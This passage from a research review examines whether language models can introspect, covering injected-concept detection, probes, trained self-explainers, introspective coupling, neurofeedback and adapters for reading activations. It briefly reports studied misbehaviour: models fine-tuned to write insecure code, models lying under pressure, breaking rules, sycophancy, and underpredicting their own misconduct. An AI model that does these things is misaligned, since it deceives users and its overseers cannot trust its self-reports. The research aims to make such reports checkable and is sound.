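Llama 3.1 70B and Qwen3-32B reproduced Lindsey's pattern on the original two kinds of trial. When they could report only an injection or nothing, they often classified the suggestion as an injection. When the researchers added the option of reporting a manipulation of the text, Llama's accuracy was near chance and it chose an injection too often, while Qwen mostly answered that nothing had happened. Gemma 3 27B largely reproduced Lindsey's result and also failed with three options. Singh and colleagues conclude that the reports may reflect a general sensitivity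 to irregularity. They do not conclude that the models are unable to introspect, and they expect that training could teach models to distinguish injections from manipulations of the text.

The test with two options is a little unfair, because neither answer is correct when there was only a suggestion. The test with three options is better, but a model can recognise the suggestion without access to its activations, since the sentence is in the prompt. A failure on those trials might therefore reflect a poor grasp of the task as much as poor self-monitoring. The test does show that when these models report an injection, their account of the cause is unreliable.

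Defenders' best reply is that sensitivity to an irregular internal state is what they claimed to find. Lindsey himself proposed anomaly detection as a possible mechanism. The model has to detect whether its activations fit the rest of the context, and what counts as normal depends on the prompt. His definition of introspective awareness requires the model to register some fact about its own state before reporting it, but that fact may be only that the state is unusual. A person can likewise know they feel dizzy and be wrong about why. Singh and colleagues concede that a genuine monitor might represent its states and still lack information about where they came from.

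Both sides agree that a causal path runs from the injected state to the report, but they still disagree about whether that path involves a second-order representation. The gates that Macar and colleagues found, for example, become less active when something upstream is out of place. One could describe them as representing that the model's state is unusual, or equally as a threshold, like the rule that Singh and colleagues imagined, which prints a message whenever an activation vector gets too large. Lindsey accepts that he has only indirect evidence of a second-order representation, and Pearson-Vogel and colleagues write that their results do not establish one.

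### A simple probe does better

Most recently, Rubin, Timmel and colleagues examined how hard the task is in *A Closer Look at Language Model Introspection* (November 2026). They gave OLMo 3 32B nine numbered sentences, injected a vector four times as long as a typical activation vector into one of them, and asked the model which sentence it was in. Guessing would be right 11.1 per cent of the time. They also trained a linear probe to answer the same question from the model's activations just before it replied.

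| Stage of training | Probe | Model's own answer |
|---|---|---|
| After 8.4 billion tokens | 98.3% | 11.1% |
| Released base model | 99.1% | 89.6% |

Early in pre-training, the activations already held the information in an easily readable form, but the model could not report it. By the end of base training it usually could, without any training as an assistant. The result depends heavily on the injection layer. When the injection was at layer 6 instead of the first layer, the released model's reports were 37.7 per cent accurate, while the probe was 83.1 per cent accurate.

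Even before training, when the model's weights were random, the probe found the right sentence 37.2 per cent of the time, compared with 11.3 per cent for a probe trained on shuffled answers. So attention carries some trace of a large disturbance to later tokens because of how the network is built, without any monitoring mechanism. Rubin and colleagues argue that a model can succeed by using this trace, without any general ability to inspect its own computation. They do not show that the model uses the same information as the probe.

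The comparison also gives an operator less practical reason to ask the model. The injected state was not visible in the text, so the model had an advantage over anyone who could read only the conversation. But someone with access to the activations and a few hundred labelled trials could locate the injection more reliably than the model did. The comparison was not quite equal, since the model answered without examples.

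In a 2026 study cited by Rubin and colleagues, Tang and colleagues found that a model's correct reports of an internal signal can rely on other information that varies with it. Training the model on cases where researchers had directly changed the signal reduced this reliance.

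## What a model learns when it is trained to explain its own computations

Training can make a model's reports about itself far more accurate, and this could happen in two ways. The model may already have had access to the state it reports and only needed to learn how to describe it. Or it may have learned a description from the training examples, in which case another model could learn the same description from those examples just as well.

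*Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations* (November 2025, revised in 2026) is the most direct test of the hypothesis that a model trained to explain its own computations does so more accurately than other models trained to explain them. Belinda Li and four colleagues at Transluce and MIT ran experiments on the internals of a target model, then fine-tuned several explainer models to describe the results in words. One explainer started as a copy of the target, and the others started as different models.

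The phrase "their own" is slightly loose, as Li and colleagues acknowledge. The explainer starts as a copy of the target model, but fine-tuning changes the explainer while the target stays frozen, so the explainer describes the model it was before fine-tuning.

### Features, swapped activations and removed hints

In the main task, the explainer describes what a sparse autoencoder feature represents. For example, if a direction in the target's activations is strongly active on "Tokyo", "NYC" and "Paris", a good description is "city names". The correct answers came from Neuronpedia, a public database of feature descriptions that automated methods produced by summarising the text that activates each feature.

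No word exists for such a direction, so the explainer has to receive the vector itself. Its prompt might be "What does v mean at layer 12?" The program looks up a vector for each token except v, where it inserts the feature's direction. The explainer then processes the direction through all its layers, as it would any token's vector. If the explainer comes from a different model, a table of weights trained along with the explainer can first convert the direction into a vector of the right size.

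Another task uses activation patching, which replaces an activation from one run with the corresponding activation from another. The researchers might run the target on "Paris is the capital of", swap in activations from a run on "Rome is the capital of", and see whether the answer changes from France to Italy. The explainer receives the text, the position of the swap and the inserted vector, and must predict whether the output would change and to what. Its prediction is checked against the target's actual output. Li and colleagues swapped activations in a quarter of the layers at once to get enough cases in which the answer changed, and they balanced the data so that an explainer could not succeed by always predicting no change.

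The remaining task uses multiple-choice exam questions with a hint such as "The answer is B". The researchers run the target with and without the hint, and the explainer predicts whether removing it would change the target's answer and, if so, to which letter. No vector goes into the prompt, so the task tests self-prediction rather than the reading of activations, much like Binder and colleagues' experiment.

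The training objective is the same each time. If q is a question about the target M, T(M, q) the answer that the experiment gave, and p the probability that the explainer assigns to that answer, training minimises

L = −E log p(T(M, q) | q), averaged over the questions.

This is the ordinary score for predicting text, applied to the words of the explanation. It rewards an explainer for giving the right words, regardless of how the explainer arrives at them, so any evidence of special access has to come from comparing explainers.

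### The target and its relatives

The main target was Llama 3.1 8B. Li and colleagues trained the explainers only on features, but also tested them on two other kinds of vector: full activations from ordinary web text, and differences between the activations for paired sentences such as the ones about Paris and Rome. To score a description, another model reads it and predicts how active the vector will be on each token of a text. The score is the correlation between predicted and true activity, multiplied by 100.

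| Explainer | Similarity to the target's activations | Held-out features | Full activations | Activation differences |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B (copy of the target) | – | 45.1 | 49.7 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 96.6% | 44.6 | 49.3 | 32.4 |
| Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 85.3% | 42.7 | 46.9 | 29.9 |
| Llama 3.1 70B, aligned | 21.5% | 45.2 | 33.8 | 20.6 |
| Qwen3-8B | 0.1% | 40.6 | 21.1 | 12.3 |
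| Llama 3.1 70B, not aligned | – | 39.5 | 12.6 | 12.2 |
| Untrained Llama 3.1 8B, best of five attempts | – | 36.4 | 43.3 | 21.0 |
| Description of the most similar training feature in the same layer | – | 29.4 | 40.7 | 28.6 |

The 70B model has almost nine times as many parameters as the target, but its size evidently did not make up for its being a different model. Without alignment, it scored 12.6 on full activations, compared with 49.7 for the target's copy. To align it, Li and colleagues first trained the conversion table to turn the target's activation for a token into something close to the 70B model's own activation for that token. With alignment, it scored 33.8.

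The copy of the target scored only 4.5 points higher than Qwen on held-out features, but 28.6 points higher on full activations, where Qwen did worse than a simple lookup of the most similar training feature. Qwen had learned to describe the kind of vector it trained on, but that skill did not transfer to other kinds.

Before any explanation training, Llama 3.1 8B scored 43.3 on full activations, taking the best of five attempts, by completing prompts such as "The meaning of the word 'v' is". Training added about 6 points, so much of the ability was there before training. This also makes it less surprising that a small adapter can let a frozen model read its own vectors. Training helped more with activation differences, raising the score from 21.0 to 32.0.

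However, Llama 3 8B, a separate model with the same architecture and very similar training, did as well as the target's copy, with no significant difference in any score. The advantage disappeared with this control, which the self-prediction studies lacked.

A smaller experiment on Gemma 2 9B is even less favourable to the hypothesis. A judge model scored each description from 0 to 100 against the correct one. The copy of the target scored 43.5. The version of Gemma that Google had fine-tuned as an assistant was not the target but scored 57.1, presumably because its extra training had made it better at following instructions. Llama, an unrelated model, scored 34.5.

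The data support the narrower claim that an explainer does better the more its representations resemble the target's. On full activations, scores fall as similarity falls, from 49.3 for Llama 3 8B to 21.1 for Qwen. Four models are too few to establish a general rule, and the aligned 70B model breaks the pattern on held-out features. But the alignment also provides experimental evidence. It gave the 70B model a better translation of the target's vectors and no other information about the target, and this closed 57 per cent of the gap on full activations, 42 per cent on activation differences and the whole gap on held-out features. The remaining gap may be due to imperfect translation, since even the aligned vectors were only 21.5 per cent similar to the target's.

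Two models can use unrelated directions for the same concept, so Qwen's similarity of 0.1 per cent does not mean that it represents different concepts.

Some of the measured differences also reflect poor labels. Li and colleagues examined 100 descriptions that the judge had scored zero, and attributed only 27 of them to real failures by the explainer. On held-out features, the copy scored slightly higher than the labels it had learned from, which scored 43.3. The aligned 70B model also beat those labels, so the copy's higher score need not mean that it had access to something beyond them.

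### Learning from fewer examples

A model also needs less training data to explain a target whose representations are similar to its own. When trained on 1,024 features per layer (0.8 per cent of the full set), the copy of the target reached 71 per cent of its final score for describing held-out features, as rated by the judge model. Qwen reached 35 per cent of its own final score, which was lower than the copy's. With this small training set, the copy scored 77 per cent of Qwen's final score.

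This fits Li's argument that an outside explainer first has to learn how the target's vectors correspond to its own. Li and colleagues did not repeat the comparison with Llama 3 8B, which would probably have learned about as fast as the copy. Still, needing fewer labels is valuable, because each one takes a lot of computation to produce.

### The other two tasks

On the other tasks, Li and colleagues had Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen3-8B explain themselves and each other. The table gives the percentage of cases in which the explainer correctly stated both whether the answer would change and what it would be. Li and colleagues reported two very different sets of results for removed hints.

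| Task | Target | Explained by a copy of the target | Explained by the other model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Swapped activations | Qwen | 64.0 | 54.1 |
| Swapped activations | Llama | 48.6 | 41.7 |
| Removed hints, results with lower scores | Qwen | 62.7 | 14.6 |
| Removed hints, results with lower scores | Llama | 18.2 | 33.1 |
| Removed hints, results with higher scores | Qwen | 83.4 | 58.1 |
| Removed hints, results with higher scores | Llama | 63.8 | 56.7 |

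For swapped activations, each target's copy was clearly the better explainer. Training also mattered a lot, since untrained models were right only 3 to 5 per cent of the time. But the explainers may not have been reading the activations. Without the inserted vector in the prompt, the copy of Qwen still scored 59.9 and the copy of Llama 45.2, and both did better than the other model did with the vector. Most of the copy's advantage in this task must therefore come from something else, such as working out from the text what the target would answer.

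The results for removed hints are harder to assess. In the set with lower scores, Qwen explained Llama much better than Llama's copy did, and the copy did slightly worse than an untrained Llama (21.0), which mostly repeated the letter in the hint. Li and colleagues note that each explainer did better on itself than on the other model, and conclude that a lack of general ability can outweigh privileged access. In the other set, each model's copy explained it better than the other model did. Only these two unrelated models were tested, so the similarity objection applies to both sets.

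Karvonen and colleagues found no such advantage with the same two models and a broader range of edits, and they are unsure why. The effect may be fragile. Or an explainer may have to learn how the target generally behaves before it can benefit from any special access, and this learning takes longer when the questions are more varied. If so, their 23,944 examples per target may have been too few.

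They also compared the trained models with Claude Opus 4.8, which read the same conversation but had no training on the target. The trained models, Qwen3-8B and the far larger Qwen3.5-397B, scored within 0.03 AUROC of Opus on every test set when predicting whether an edit would change the behaviour. On a larger set that included vaguer cases, they beat Opus by 0.015 and 0.033. Training therefore brought the models roughly up to the level of a strong outside reader, which is useful for an 8-billion-parameter model, but a model could reach that level without any access to its own states.

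The results were less encouraging when Karvonen and colleagues trained the models to write open-ended explanations of what caused a behaviour. They then tested whether these explanations helped other models predict the effects of edits. The explanations helped weak predictors but misled strong ones, because the trained models had learned to propose specific causes with confidence and were often wrong. The trained models seem to have learned a style of explanation more than they gained access to the reasons for the behaviour.

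### The shared-representation objection

A sceptic can accept nearly all of Li and colleagues' results on features and still deny that they involve any faculty of self-knowledge. On this view, the copy is good at describing the target's vectors because both models use the same vectors for the same things. Another model that used them in the same way would have this advantage too, even if it were not a copy of the target. Llama 3 8B was not a copy, and it described the target's vectors as well as the copy did.

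The objection also changes what one can conclude from activation decoders. Decoders usually work better when they start from the target's own weights. Barez and colleagues count this as indirect evidence for privileged access, since it suggests that the target already encodes much of what is needed to interpret its activations. But it is equally good evidence that the decoder and the target merely share a code. The survey also lists contrary results, including a finding that a system can do well on standard tests of putting activations into words without seeing the target's activations.

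Li's essay on introspective interpretability suggests a reply, although it does not address the objection directly. She treats shared representations as the reason to expect an advantage, not as a rival explanation for it. Her main argument for privileged access is the practical one that, with the same resources, a model that explains itself should reveal failures that would be hard to detect from outside. On this view, someone who wants good explanations from few labels should start from the target model's own weights, whether or not the result is called privileged access.

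That is sound advice for anyone building an explainer, but it gives up the stronger claim. Li describes privileged access as a test of whether a model relies on "something truly intrinsic", and a tie with a closely related model suggests that the explainers needed nothing intrinsic to the target. She also argues that a model has direct access to all its computations, while an outside explainer has only what someone gives it. This may be right, but the feature experiment can't support it, because the copy received a single vector from the target, just as the other explainers did.

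However, the researcher David Demitri Africa points out that an explainer sharing a model's representations and data is not structurally independent of the model it is supposed to audit.

### Dispositions that come from training

Each explainer described so far received a vector or a text as input. Models can also report general tendencies that they acquired in fine-tuning, but it is less clear what information those reports could be based on.

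In a 2025 study, Plunkett and colleagues fine-tuned models to make choices using randomly assigned weights for different factors, then asked them to report those weights. For example, a model trained to count quiet surroundings twice as heavily as floor space when choosing between flats would have to report that ratio. The models reported their weights with substantial accuracy. Training them to report some preferences made them more accurate about others, including preferences they had before any of this fine-tuning.

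Because the weights were chosen at random, nobody can guess them from common sense, the way Nisbett and Wilson's observers guessed people's reasons, so an accurate report must depend on what fine-tuning did to the model. But an outsider with the fine-tuning examples could estimate the weights from the choices, much as researchers do with human participants. The models' accuracy therefore shows a causal link between their dispositions and their reports, but it doesn't show whether they can report the weights more accurately than an outsider with the same data.

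Betley and colleagues studied broader dispositions in *Tell Me About Yourself* (2025). They fine-tuned models on examples of a behaviour, such as making risky economic decisions or writing insecure code, without any description of it. The models could then describe the behaviour, for instance by stating that the code they write is insecure. Karvonen and colleagues distinguish such reports about a model's general properties from explanations of what caused a particular answer.

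These models' self-descriptions have at least two possible explanations besides introspection. Fine-tuning may store a summary in the weights, such as "I prefer quiet flats", which the model later recalls as it recalls that Paris is the capital of France. In Betley and colleagues' case, training on insecure code may push the model towards writing as a careless or malicious programmer would, and its self-description would then fit that role. The model could also, when asked, work out what it would choose in a few imaginary cases and infer from those choices how much weight it gives each factor.

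A live state seems the least likely source. If someone asks a model how much it cares about quiet when it has no flat to choose, it isn't weighing quiet against space, so it has no current weighing to observe. To find evidence of a live state, researchers would have to interrupt the model during an actual choice, use steering to change how much one attribute counts in that run only, and check whether the reported weight changes to match, since a report based on a stored summary would stay the same.

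The difference matters to anyone who relies on such reports, because a stored summary is accurate only while the model behaves as it did when the summary formed, and developers often train a model further.

### When behaviour changes after the explanations are fixed

*Introspective Coupling* (Guo, Ruis and colleagues, 2026) tested whether trained explanations go out of date in this way. Training a model to explain its behaviour can itself make the explanations outdated, because the training also changes that behaviour.

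Their main model was Qwen3-8B, and most of their experiments used exam questions with hints, as in Li and colleagues' last task. They recorded how the original model's answers changed when they removed the hint, and fine-tuned the model on those records, which they never updated. They also penalised it for changing its ordinary behaviour. With p₀ for the original model's probabilities and p for the current model's, training minimised

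L = −E log p(e | q) + λ · E KL(p₀(y | x) ‖ p(y | x)).

The first term rewards the model for giving the recorded explanation e when asked the question q. The second term grows as the two models' answers y to ordinary inputs x diverge, and λ sets how much this term counts.

The penalty reduced the change in behaviour but didn't eliminate it. Suppose the original model answered A with the hint and B without it, and the trained model answers B either way. The recorded explanation says that without the hint the answer would change to B, but now it would stay at B. On held-out questions where the old and new explanations differed, Guo and colleagues found that the trained model's explanation matched its new behaviour 79 per cent of the time.

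They repeated the experiment on two other tasks. In the first, the model judged whether the author of a Reddit post was in the wrong, and the cue was an instruction that framed the story in the first or third person. The explanations matched the new behaviour in 82 per cent of such cases. In the second, the model decided whether to refuse a request, and the cue was the user's claimed role, such as fiction writer. The figure was 63 per cent on this harder task, in which the model had to predict a property of a whole reply.

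Guo and colleagues call this introspective coupling. The result is surprising because every training example described the old behaviour. Without the penalty (λ = 0), behaviour changed more, and the explanations instead fitted the original model better than the current one.

The coupling also appears inside the model. Guo and colleagues took pairs of questions with the same hint but different outcomes, swapped activations between them at many layers and tokens, and measured the effect on the model's answer and on its explanation. The two effects correlated at 0.89 in the model trained with the penalty and at 0.53 in the model trained without it. The coupled model seems to use much of the same computation to explain an answer as to produce it.

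### What the coupling depends on

Coupling appeared once λ reached about 0.005, roughly when the penalty began to keep the model's behaviour close to the original. This could mean either that coupling requires the model to stay close to the original model, or that it requires the model to stay close to whatever the training explanations describe.

To separate them, Guo and colleagues rewrote the explanations at every step of training so that a chosen share matched the model's current behaviour and the rest were wrong. Coupling occurred when at least 70 per cent of the explanations were right. At 60 per cent or below, the model's explanations matched neither its current nor its old behaviour well. The model's resemblance to the original was about the same throughout, so coupling depended on how many of the training explanations matched its current behaviour.

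Guo and colleagues gradually replaced Qwen's explanations with ones that described Llama 3.1 8B, while the penalty still kept the trained model's behaviour close to Qwen's. Even when all the explanations described Llama, the trained model explained its own behaviour better than it explained either original model's, though its accuracy about itself fell from 88 to 69 per cent.

This result is hard to reconcile with the 70 per cent threshold, because the correct explanations for Qwen and Llama agree on only 53 per cent of questions. Perhaps another model's answers are easier to learn from than random errors because they at least follow from the question. In any case, the threshold probably isn't a constant developers could rely on. Guo and colleagues also report that varying the learning rate produced evidence that agreement isn't the only factor.

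### Explaining behaviour learned elsewhere

A developer would also want the explanations to reflect changes caused by other training. To test this, Guo and colleagues trained the model to explain its answers to real exam questions while also teaching it answers to nonsense questions about invented subjects, on which it could have had no earlier opinions. The model received no explanations for the nonsense questions, but it correctly predicted the effect of removing a hint from them 90.5 per cent of the time, and 79.8 per cent for new nonsense questions. A model that had learned only from the real questions predicted its answers no better than chance.

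They then added more realistic training data, including ordinary chatbot conversations, warm and empathetic replies of a kind that makes models more sycophantic, and direct refusals. Each addition changed the model's behaviour on the original task, and its explanations changed to match in all four combinations they tried. They suggest that developers could use this to monitor side effects of training without collecting new explanations each time.

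These results are strong evidence against the idea that training taught the model a fixed description of itself, but they don't show that it reads a stored record of its reasons. The prompt for an explanation contains the whole exam question, including the hint, so the model can work out what it would answer without the hint and report that. This self-simulation would explain why the reports stay accurate when the model's behaviour changes, since any change in how it answers also changes the simulation. The shared computation that Guo and colleagues found fits this account well.

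Guo and colleagues show that an explainer model describes its current self better than its former self. They call this a different and potentially stronger version of privileged access, but privileged access concerns how well two explainers describe the same model. In their study, the only other explainer of the nonsense answers was a model that had never been exposed to that behaviour. A fairer comparison would use a closely related model trained on the current model's answers.

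Each of their models also learned to explain only one kind of cue, so it is uncertain how far the coupling extends. Karvonen and colleagues tried a similar penalty when they trained Qwen3-8B on a wider range of prompt edits. The penalty kept the model's ordinary behaviour almost unchanged, but the model became no better at predicting what an edit would do.

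## Giving a model tools to inspect itself

A model trained to explain itself must rely on its own computation to work out facts about itself. An operator could instead measure the model from outside and give it the results.

An operator can help a model inspect itself at three levels. The first is to show the model records of its past behaviour, such as how often it gave way to users in earlier tests. The second is to give it readings of its activations, such as a probe's score, the label of an active feature, or an activation vector inserted into its prompt. The third is to let it change its own states, for example by switching off a component, and observe the effects.

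### What a shared reading can add

Under Song and colleagues' computation-based definition, these readings give a model no privileged access because a third party can obtain them with the same amount of computation, as with the thermometer in their example.

A tool can still give a model information it could not otherwise use. Some results form too deep in the model for the early layers to retrieve. If a program measures such a result and writes it into the conversation, every layer can use it from then on, though so can anyone else who reads the conversation.

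The model might also use the reading better than anyone else could. If the reading is an activation vector, the model's layers are already trained to process such vectors. If it is a score, the model can combine it with activations that nobody has measured. For example, if a probe indicates that an answer is probably wrong, the model might use the stored states behind the answer to find the doubtful step, which an outsider with only the score could not do.

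To test this, researchers have to hand the same reading to another model. Write Q(A, B) for how accurately model A predicts model B without the reading, and Qr(A, B) for its accuracy with the reading. The value of the reading to A is then

G(A, B) = Qr(A, B) − Q(A, B),

and a model M makes better use of its own reading than a rival N does if G(M, M) > G(N, M). Suppose, to take invented numbers, that the reading raises M's accuracy about itself from 60 to 70 per cent and N's accuracy about M from 50 to 65 per cent. M is still ahead, but N has gained more from the reading. The rivals should be about as capable as M and should include a close relative, since otherwise any advantage may come from similarity.

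### Records of past behaviour

Blandfort and Pawar made a comparison of this kind with behavioural records. They showed each model its measured rates on some conditions of an evaluation, such as certain exam subjects in the sycophancy test, and asked it to predict its rates on the others. The predictions had an average correlation of 0.19 with the model's actual behaviour, up from 0.04 when it had only a description of the situation. They then gave the same history to Claude Sonnet 4 as an outside analyst and told it which model it was profiling. Its predictions had an average correlation of 0.28. The paired difference was 0.10, with a 95 per cent interval from 0.02 to 0.19.

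Claude Sonnet 4 may simply be better at finding patterns in a table of rates than some of the smaller models in the study. But Blandfort and Pawar also found that models did no better with their own history than with another model's, which a difference in ability can't explain.

The analyst's lead varied between evaluations. It was largest on the test of lying under pressure, where the analyst scored 0.66 and the models 0.21. On sycophancy the scores were almost equal, and on breaking the airline's rules the models did better (0.15 against −0.12). Models tend to predict little or no misconduct for themselves, which may have kept them from using a record of their own lies. Whatever the reason, an operator with such a record can give it to whichever model reads it best.

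### Scores fed back into the conversation

In the neurofeedback experiments described earlier, models received labels computed from their own activations. Ji-An and colleagues found that models predicted new labels significantly worse than an ideal observer, which represents the theoretical upper limit on accuracy given the activations. A model could also infer the labels from its text, so later experiments removed that clue.

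*In-Context Neurofeedback* had a model repeat one fixed sentence for 50 turns. After each turn, a probe read the model's activations on the sentence and returned a probability p, for example that the sentence's sentiment was positive. The model saw only a score and an instruction to maximise it. In some sessions the score was 100p, rounded down; in others it was 100 minus that number; and in others it was random. If the model could use the feedback, p should have ended up higher under the first rule than under the second.

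The researchers tested four open models with probes for sentiment, moral acceptability and truth at five depths. They measured the probe's output and the model's own judgement of the sentence, making 120 comparisons in all. The difference was significant and in the expected direction in 45 of these. The effects were small and unevenly distributed, with 24 of the 45 coming from sentiment and 19 from one model, Qwen3-8B.

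Even these effects may have a simpler cause. In the middle layer, the sentiment readings rose over the session regardless of the feedback. This rise improves a model's scores under the first rule and worsens them under the second. A long run of good scores in the conversation could by itself make the reading for a neutral sentence more positive, which would also explain why sentiment produced most of the significant results.

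*Cross-Model In-Context Neurofeedback Reveals (Limited) Activation Control in LLMs* adds the comparison with another model. A writer model produces sentences to try to raise or lower a score, which is computed from a subject model's activations as the subject processes those sentences. The writer may be the subject itself or a different model, and it sees the same kind of score either way. The researchers used 42 kinds of score, most of them chosen to have no obvious connection with the text, and scaled each so that the middle 98 per cent of ordinary sentences spanned 100 points.

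Over 20 turns, Gemma 4 31B moved its own readings 24 points in the requested direction and Qwen3.5-27B moved its own by 11. Three other models hardly moved theirs. But Gemma and Qwen moved other models' readings by similar amounts. To allow for differences in skill, the researchers estimated how far each model S should move its own readings if it had no special access:

expected effect = m + a(S) + b(S),

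where m is the average effect when writer and subject are different models, a(S) is how much better than average S is as a writer, and b(S) is how much more easily than average its readings move, whoever writes. No model did significantly better on itself than this sum predicted. The writers had evidently learned from the scores which sentences worked, and could do that just as well with a stranger's activations as with their own.

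The researchers then held the sentence constant, so an outside writer could not affect the result. Only the model processing the sentence could change how it was processed. After 30 turns, the gap between Qwen3.5-27B's readings under instructions to raise the score and under instructions to lower it was 1.8 points wider with real feedback than without it. The figure was 1.1 for Qwen3.6-27B and 0.4 for Gemma 4 31B, while seven other models stayed within 0.2 points of zero. Telling the two Qwen models how the score was computed made no difference, but Gemma showed an effect only when it had this information.

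A few models can use scores read from their activations to shift those activations slightly. The text was the same throughout, so this is good evidence that the models have some control, but it is weaker evidence of self-knowledge because nobody has traced how the scores lead to the shift.

### Adapters for a frozen model

A score reduces an activation vector to one number. An operator can instead insert the whole vector into the model's prompt and ask the model what the vector means, but this works poorly without training. The model describes each vector correctly only within a narrow range of strengths, and outside that range it produces fluent but unrelated descriptions.

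Pepper, McKenzie and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Self-Interpretation from Interpretability Artifacts*, trained a small adapter to fix this and left the model's own weights alone. The simplest useful version transforms a vector h into

f(h) = αh + b,

where α is a single number and b, the bias, is a vector of the same length as h. If h has d numbers, the adapter has d + 1 parameters, or 4,097 for Llama 3.1 8B. The program puts f(h) in place of one token's vector at the start of the model, and the frozen model then writes a description. Training adjusts only α and b, using vectors that already have labels, such as sparse autoencoder features.

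Pepper and colleagues compared several adapters by their loss on features left out of training, where lower is better.

| Adapter | Trained parameters | Loss |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 4.834 |
| Scaling only | 1 | 4.543 |
| Scaling and bias | 4,097 | 1.787 |
| Scaling, bias and a restricted matrix | about 528,000 | 1.619 |
| Full matrix and bias | 16.8 million | 1.743 |

Adding the bias lowers the loss by 2.76, about 85 per cent of the best adapter's total improvement of 3.22. The full-matrix adapter has about 32 times as many parameters as the restricted-matrix one but does worse, because it largely memorises its training features.

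The bias is the same for every vector, so it can't contain information about any particular one. When the researchers gave the adapter a vector of zeros, the model wrote a generic description, and when they trained on labels in capital letters, its answers were in capitals. Much of the drop in loss must therefore come from learning what labels generally look like.

The adapter's accuracy is better evidence that the model can read the vectors. In one test, each vector came from a prompt about one of nearly 50,000 Wikipedia topics, and the researchers used the model's description to search for the topic. With a trained scale α and bias b, the right topic came first 79.4 per cent of the time, compared with 1.3 per cent without training. A full matrix raised this to 93.7 per cent. Since α and b are the same for every topic, the information that distinguishes topics has to come from the vector,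 and the frozen model has to interpret it. The model could apparently do most of this already when given the vector in a suitable form.

The adapter can also produce better descriptions than the labels it was trained on. Pepper and colleagues scored each description of a feature by having a model write texts that matched it and checking whether the feature became active. With Llama 3.3 70B, descriptions from an adapter with a restricted matrix succeeded 70 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent for the original labels. One feature of the 8-billion-parameter model had the label "The assistant should complete a code snippet", which succeeded 2 per cent of the time. The untrained method described the feature as a small hill or mound of earth, while the adapter described it as event listeners and callback functions in code, which succeeded every time. The best adapter for the smaller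 model only tied with the original labels on a different measure, which tests whether a description helps recognise texts that activate a feature.

They also looked for reasoning steps that a model doesn't write down. Asked for the birthplace of the author of *The Republic*, a model can answer "Athens" without mentioning Plato. In 500 such questions, the missing person or thing appeared at least once in the adapter's descriptions in 91.0 per cent of cases, compared with 56.4 per cent without training and 85.6 per cent for a set of linear probes. However, the researchers decoded every token at every layer ten times, and only about 4 per cent of the adapter's descriptions contained the name, even in cases where both the trained and untrained methods succeeded. An operator who didn't already know the name would have to pick it out from the other descriptions.

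Larger models may do better at this because they know more about the topics, not because they are better at reading vectors. To allow for that, the researchers also asked each model to describe a topic without naming it. According to Pepper and colleagues' own summary of the work, the share of these descriptions that put the right topic in the top 100 search results rose from 93.4 per cent for the 7-billion version of Qwen 2.5 to 97.7 per cent for the 72-billion version. For descriptions of inserted vectors, the share rose from 74.4 to 84.8 per cent, so the gap narrowed from 19 points to 13.

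Pepper and colleagues argue that freezing the model preserves whatever privileged access it has, because the interpreter and the subject are the same model. This is an advantage over fine-tuning, which changes the explainer. But testing for privileged access requires checking whether another model with its own adapter describes the same vectors less well, and their main comparisons are with probes and with activation oracles, which start as copies of the subject. The closest evidence comes from *Training Language Models to Explain Their Own Computations*, where Llama 3 8B described Llama 3.1 8B's vectors as well as a copy of Llama 3.1 8B did. This suggests that a closely related model with an adapter would probably do well too.

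The operator also chooses what the frozen model reads, by taking a vector from one run and inserting it into another. The model does not need to recognize the vector as its own.

### Networks that experiment on themselves

A system that can change its own states can learn what its parts do by switching them off. In *Can Neural Networks Learn by Experimenting on Themselves?*, Tomaszewski (August 2026) calls this self-interventional learning. The study used small synthetic networks and image classifiers, not language models.

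Each synthetic network had 24 components with roles that Tomaszewski knew but the learning program did not. The program switched off components singly and in pairs, measured how much the network's output changed, and trained a predictor on the results. The predictor then had to estimate the effect of interventions that the program had never tried. With C for the size of an effect, the interaction between components i and j is

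J(i, j) = C(i and j off) − C(i off) − C(j off).

Suppose i and j can replace each other, so that switching off either one alone has an effect of 0.01 but switching off both has an effect of 0.20 (these numbers are invented). J is then 0.18. If i and j instead work only as a pair, switching off one has the same effect as switching off both, and J is negative.

Several of the predictions held up. As the number of pairs tried rose from 4 to 56, the average error on untried pairs fell from 0.034 to 0.015. In another experiment, Tomaszewski shuffled the results among the pairs before training, and the error was 0.074 instead of 0.014, so the predictor depended on which intervention had caused which effect. The program was much better than a method that only added up single effects at finding components that could stand in for each other, but it failed to find the components that worked only as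 a pair.

It was less clear that the predictor helped the program act. The program had to choose which of six pairs of components to switch off to do the least damage, and its choices were scored from 0 (best) to 1 (worst). Using the predictor lowered the average score to 0.26, from 0.38 for random choices. But simply adding the recorded effects of switching off each component alone worked about as well, with no significant difference. Most pairs don't interact, so the sum is nearly exact for them.

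The image classifiers gave a similar result. Tomaszewski used the same approach to choose repairs that would protect a network against damage. On Fashion-MNIST, a set of clothing pictures, choosing repairs with the learned predictor made damaged networks 0.55 percentage points more accurate than choosing them by direct testing with the same budget. On CIFAR-10, a set of ordinary photographs, the gain was 0.03 points, indistinguishable from zero.

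It is also debatable whether these networks experimented on themselves. In the synthetic experiments, a separate regression program learned from the interventions, and the network itself did not change how it worked. An outsider running the same program on the same network would get the same predictor. The results show that interventions are informative but give no reason to think a network learns more from them than an observer would.

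### Language models that use interpretability tools

Language models already use tools to read activations, but mostly to study other models. The agent in *Pitfalls in Evaluating Interpretability Agents* (2026) can call a logit lens, which turns activations from a middle layer into scores for the next token. It can also inspect attention patterns and swap activations between runs. At each step it names a tool and the inputs, and an external program runs the tool and returns the results to the agent's context. A judge then compares the agent's hypothesis with what human researchers found.

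*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) gives an agent similar tools, including steering, to work out what another model was fine-tuned for. It also runs an agent that can question the model but has no activation readings, which makes it possible to measure how much the readings help.

An operator could use these tools on a copy of the agent. Reading the agent's current run is more complicated. Each result that enters the context changes later activations, so the agent always learns about a slightly earlier state.

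Few experiments have given a model tools to inspect itself. Neurofeedback comes close, but the operator chooses the reading and the model can't request a different one. Some informal trials have let a model call a tool that steers a feature in its own activations and then rate how it feels. These ratings can't be checked against anything, and a model that knows it has just used the tool may expect its rating to change. A sham tool that does nothing would help separate the effect of steering from the effect of expectation.

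Other studies measure a model's uncertainty without giving it the measurement. *The Illusion of Insight in Reasoning Models* (2026) computes the entropy of each next-token distribution,

H = −Σ p(v) log p(v), with the sum running over the vocabulary,

which is high when the model spreads its probability over many tokens. The researchers then ask the question again with an added cue such as "Wait, we need to reconsider", and compare the results for the most uncertain fifth of answers with those for the rest. The model sees the cue but not the entropy.

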